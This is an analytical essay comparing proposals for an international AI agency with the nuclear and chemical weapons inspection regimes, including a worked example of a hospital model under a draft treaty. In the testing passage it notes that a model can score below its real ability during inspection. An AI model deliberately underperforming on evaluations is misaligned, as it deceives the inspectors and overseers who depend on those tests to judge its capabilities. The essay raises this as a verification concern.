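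*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same objection more precisely. The IAEA's findings carry weight because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but nobody can measure an AI model's capabilities in a comparable way. An "IAEA for AI" that did not solve this problem would copy the institution without its "epistemic foundation".

The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister. A medical model and a general model can also look identical from outside, but no equivalent measurement exists for general ability. Researchers who study the inner workings of models hope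 to find one, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would all accept.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel. It works because a few countries control materials that others cannot get elsewhere, and they can refuse to sell to a country that won't accept inspection. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, but smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Better algorithms can also achieve the same result with fewer chips.

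Their most damaging point is that if free public models are good enough for most businesses and armies, governments have less reason to want large numbers of restricted chips, and so less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for them. Access to chips is the main reward the AI draft offers its members.

A third difference they describe is that a single old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while an AI model's value rises gradually with its performance. They accept that a breakthrough in superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but they call superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept". This is their main disagreement with advocates of a ban. A ban aims to prevent the breakthrough they set aside, so the argument about gradual value is weak against it. The argument about supply applies whether or not superintelligence is possible.

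Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence in 2023 that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* found that nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to the destruction of the world. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers have since asked the US government, on 28 July 2026, to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request doesn't prove that the danger is real, but belief in it is becoming more common in the industry, and the IAEA itself rests on a shared belief in a danger.

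The critics suggest alternatives. Afina and Lewis propose a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI products, and an international panel like the one that assesses climate science. Horowitz and Kahn also favour the FDA, along with the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. These would suit most ordinary uses of AI, including hospital software. But the FDA examines products that companies want to sell. A company that built a prohibited model for its own use would not submit it, and a scientific panel would have no right to look for it.

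In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), Akash Wasil, who worked on both 2024 surveys, examines a different weakness. He thinks the IAEA and the OPCW give governments information they badly need but cannot punish anyone. His examples include the Iran deal, which the United States left, and Syria, which Russia protected in the Security Council. Compliance depends on the interests of the large powers, and Wasil does not expect an AI agreement to be different.

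He still favours an agreement, because it would only have to last long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced AI safely, and he mentions 10, 30 or 50 years. The Iran deal had operated for little more than two years when the United States withdrew.

The best replies to the critics describe what an agency could do without a perfect measurement. Krawec's list includes several tools, such as voluntary reports, that don't involve radioactivity. AI Frontiers has also published an argument that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for new technology. That would help most with large companies that both governments already know about.

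Engineers have also started testing some of the missing tools. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats declared computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies would profit from demand for verification, and Amodo's account of its unfinished pilot gives no results. Published failures would be more useful to treaty negotiators than a successful demonstration, because they would show how much a determined cheat could hide.

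### Peaceful technology in return for inspection

Governments accepted nuclear inspectors partly because they got something in return. In the 1960s, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union then entered a tacit partnership to stop the spread. Under the resulting treaty, members without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them and accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers, in Article VI, to pursue disarmament.

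The IAEA still carries out both sides of the exchange by promoting nuclear technology and controlling it, a dual mission that Law and Ho discuss. The agency's Technical Cooperation Programme gives members equipment, material and training, and Krawec suggests that researchers look for an AI equivalent. The OPCW offers similar help on a smaller scale, such as training in chemical safety.

The nuclear treaty was unequal from the start. It does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, though they have volunteered some civilian sites of their own choosing for inspection. Germany and Japan have had to account for every kilogram of plutonium, while France and Britain could make bombs from theirs. The five nuclear powers have also not disarmed, more than half a century after promising to pursue it, and in 2017 a large group of other states adopted a treaty banning nuclear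 weapons. The chemical convention avoids this complaint by applying the same ban and the same inspections to all its members.

The AI draft offers members access to chips, as the nuclear treaty offers access to reactors. Article VI presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members and denial for sales to outsiders. This could be a stronger incentive than the nuclear one. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and many countries have never wanted a reactor, whereas nearly every government wants AI for its hospitals, companies and armed forces. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member states, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could cut off that access too. Members could not stop outsiders from running public models on chips they already have.

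On paper, the draft is more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its training limits also apply to the United States and China. But those two countries would have privileges beyond their vetoes over exemptions and training runs. The whole council would have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even between members, so India could buy chips but would need both Washington and Beijing to agree before it could buy the machines to make them. The reduced physical access to sensitive military sites would mostly benefit countries with large armed forces, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could look unfair.

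The draft could ease the complaint by adding members to the council or by guaranteeing other countries a share of computing power for exempt work. A guaranteed share would give those countries something to lose by leaving, even if they resented the veto.

### A hospital model under the draft agreement

Suppose a group of Canadian hospitals wants to train a diagnostic model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It rents a declared data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, where the run would take about a week.

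The Canadian government reports the run to the agency in advance and opens the code and the patient records to inspectors. The data centre is already on a register that Canada must update at least every 90 days. The chemical convention is a close precedent, since governments declare each year what their chemical companies plan to make. But the companies do not have to declare how they make it, and neither treaty system requires a civilian developer to hand over its complete method before starting work.

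The agency then classifies the project. The Director-General can exempt it as medical technology, but the agency must also check whether its methods count as restricted research. Agency staff should ask which weights the training starts from. If the hospitals train from scratch, the run is three times the limit for new models. If they start from a public model such as gpt-oss-120B, the run is thirty times the limit for further training, and the finished model would also have the public model's general abilities. The agency could reasonably insist that the hospitals train from scratch, although they would then need more ordinary text in their training data.

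The chemical schedules are a precedent for sorting work into classes, but they classify substances by published criteria. Judging one applicant's purpose is more like export licensing. Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, a programme in which the US State Department checks some foreign buyers of military equipment before it grants a licence and again after delivery.

American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which is too large for the presumption of approval that smaller exempt runs can get. Neither treaty system gives two foreign governments a veto over ordinary civilian work in a third country. The OPCW does not license chemical production, although members needed its approval to convert former weapons factories to civilian use.

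American nuclear cooperation agreements come closer, since they usually require US consent before a partner reprocesses US-supplied fuel. Partners accept this because they chose an American supplier, but Canada would need China's permission even if China had supplied nothing.

Inspectors stay at the site during the run. Votkinsk is a precedent, though the inspectors there had no say over production. The AI agency could also order a pause, whereas no international inspectorate can stop a reactor or a chemical plant. The nearest precedents for this power are domestic, such as the American rule that meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

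A pause also requires fast testing. With one test a day, this site could do about 4 × 10^23 FLOP of training between tests, roughly 40 times the amount that needs approval. Since a model can score below its real ability, inspectors should treat a passing result only as permission to continue for another day.

Suppose the model passes, and the hospitals want to use it. The FDA's Canadian counterpart would check whether it diagnoses illness safely, but would not ask what else it can do. The draft lets the agency keep a copy of the final model and sets no rule for where other copies may go. The treaties offer two different precedents:

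- Under the chemical convention, a non-member that buys a Schedule 3 chemical must certify that it will use it only for permitted purposes, will not pass it on, and will name the final users. Each hospital could sign a similar certificate for its copy of the weights.
- Russia supplies fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and takes the spent fuel back, so Iran gets the electricity without keeping the plutonium. Hospitals could likewise send their scans to a monitored data centre and get back a diagnosis, without ever holding the weights.

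The certificate would cost less and keep working if the network failed. Hosting the model centrally would protect the treaty much better, because a signature does not stop anyone from copying a file.

Eight months later, an engineer tells the agency that colleagues are training the model on contracts and software. The hospital group is also publicly advertising for programmers. If the new training stays below 10^22 FLOP, it is probably legal unless the exemption has a condition against it.

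If the exemption has such a condition, the agency can start by asking questions, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar graduated response for AI, with escalating penalties. Inspectors could compare the hospitals' model with the approved version and ask for records of any later training.

If the hospitals refuse, another member could ask for a challenge inspection. Under the chemical convention, the inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council voted to stop it. Article III of the AI draft instead requires its own Executive Council to approve challenge inspections by consensus. The United States and China might easily agree to inspect a Canadian hospital, but if the hospital were in Texas or Shanghai, its own government could block the inspection.

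The Uppsala team's automatic trigger would avoid that veto, but it might never activate, because the engineers could do the extra training on sixteen chips in a hospital basement. The draft allows those chips to stay outside declared facilities.

If inspectors confirm the suspicion, the agency can withdraw the exemption. There is a precedent for going further in the IAEA's statute, which lets the IAEA take back material and equipment it has supplied to a state that breaks the rules. The AI agency could cut off the hospitals' access the same afternoon if they had only sent scans to a monitored data centre. But if each hospital had its own copy of the model, inspectors could delete every copy on the list and still not know whether an engineer had taken another one home.
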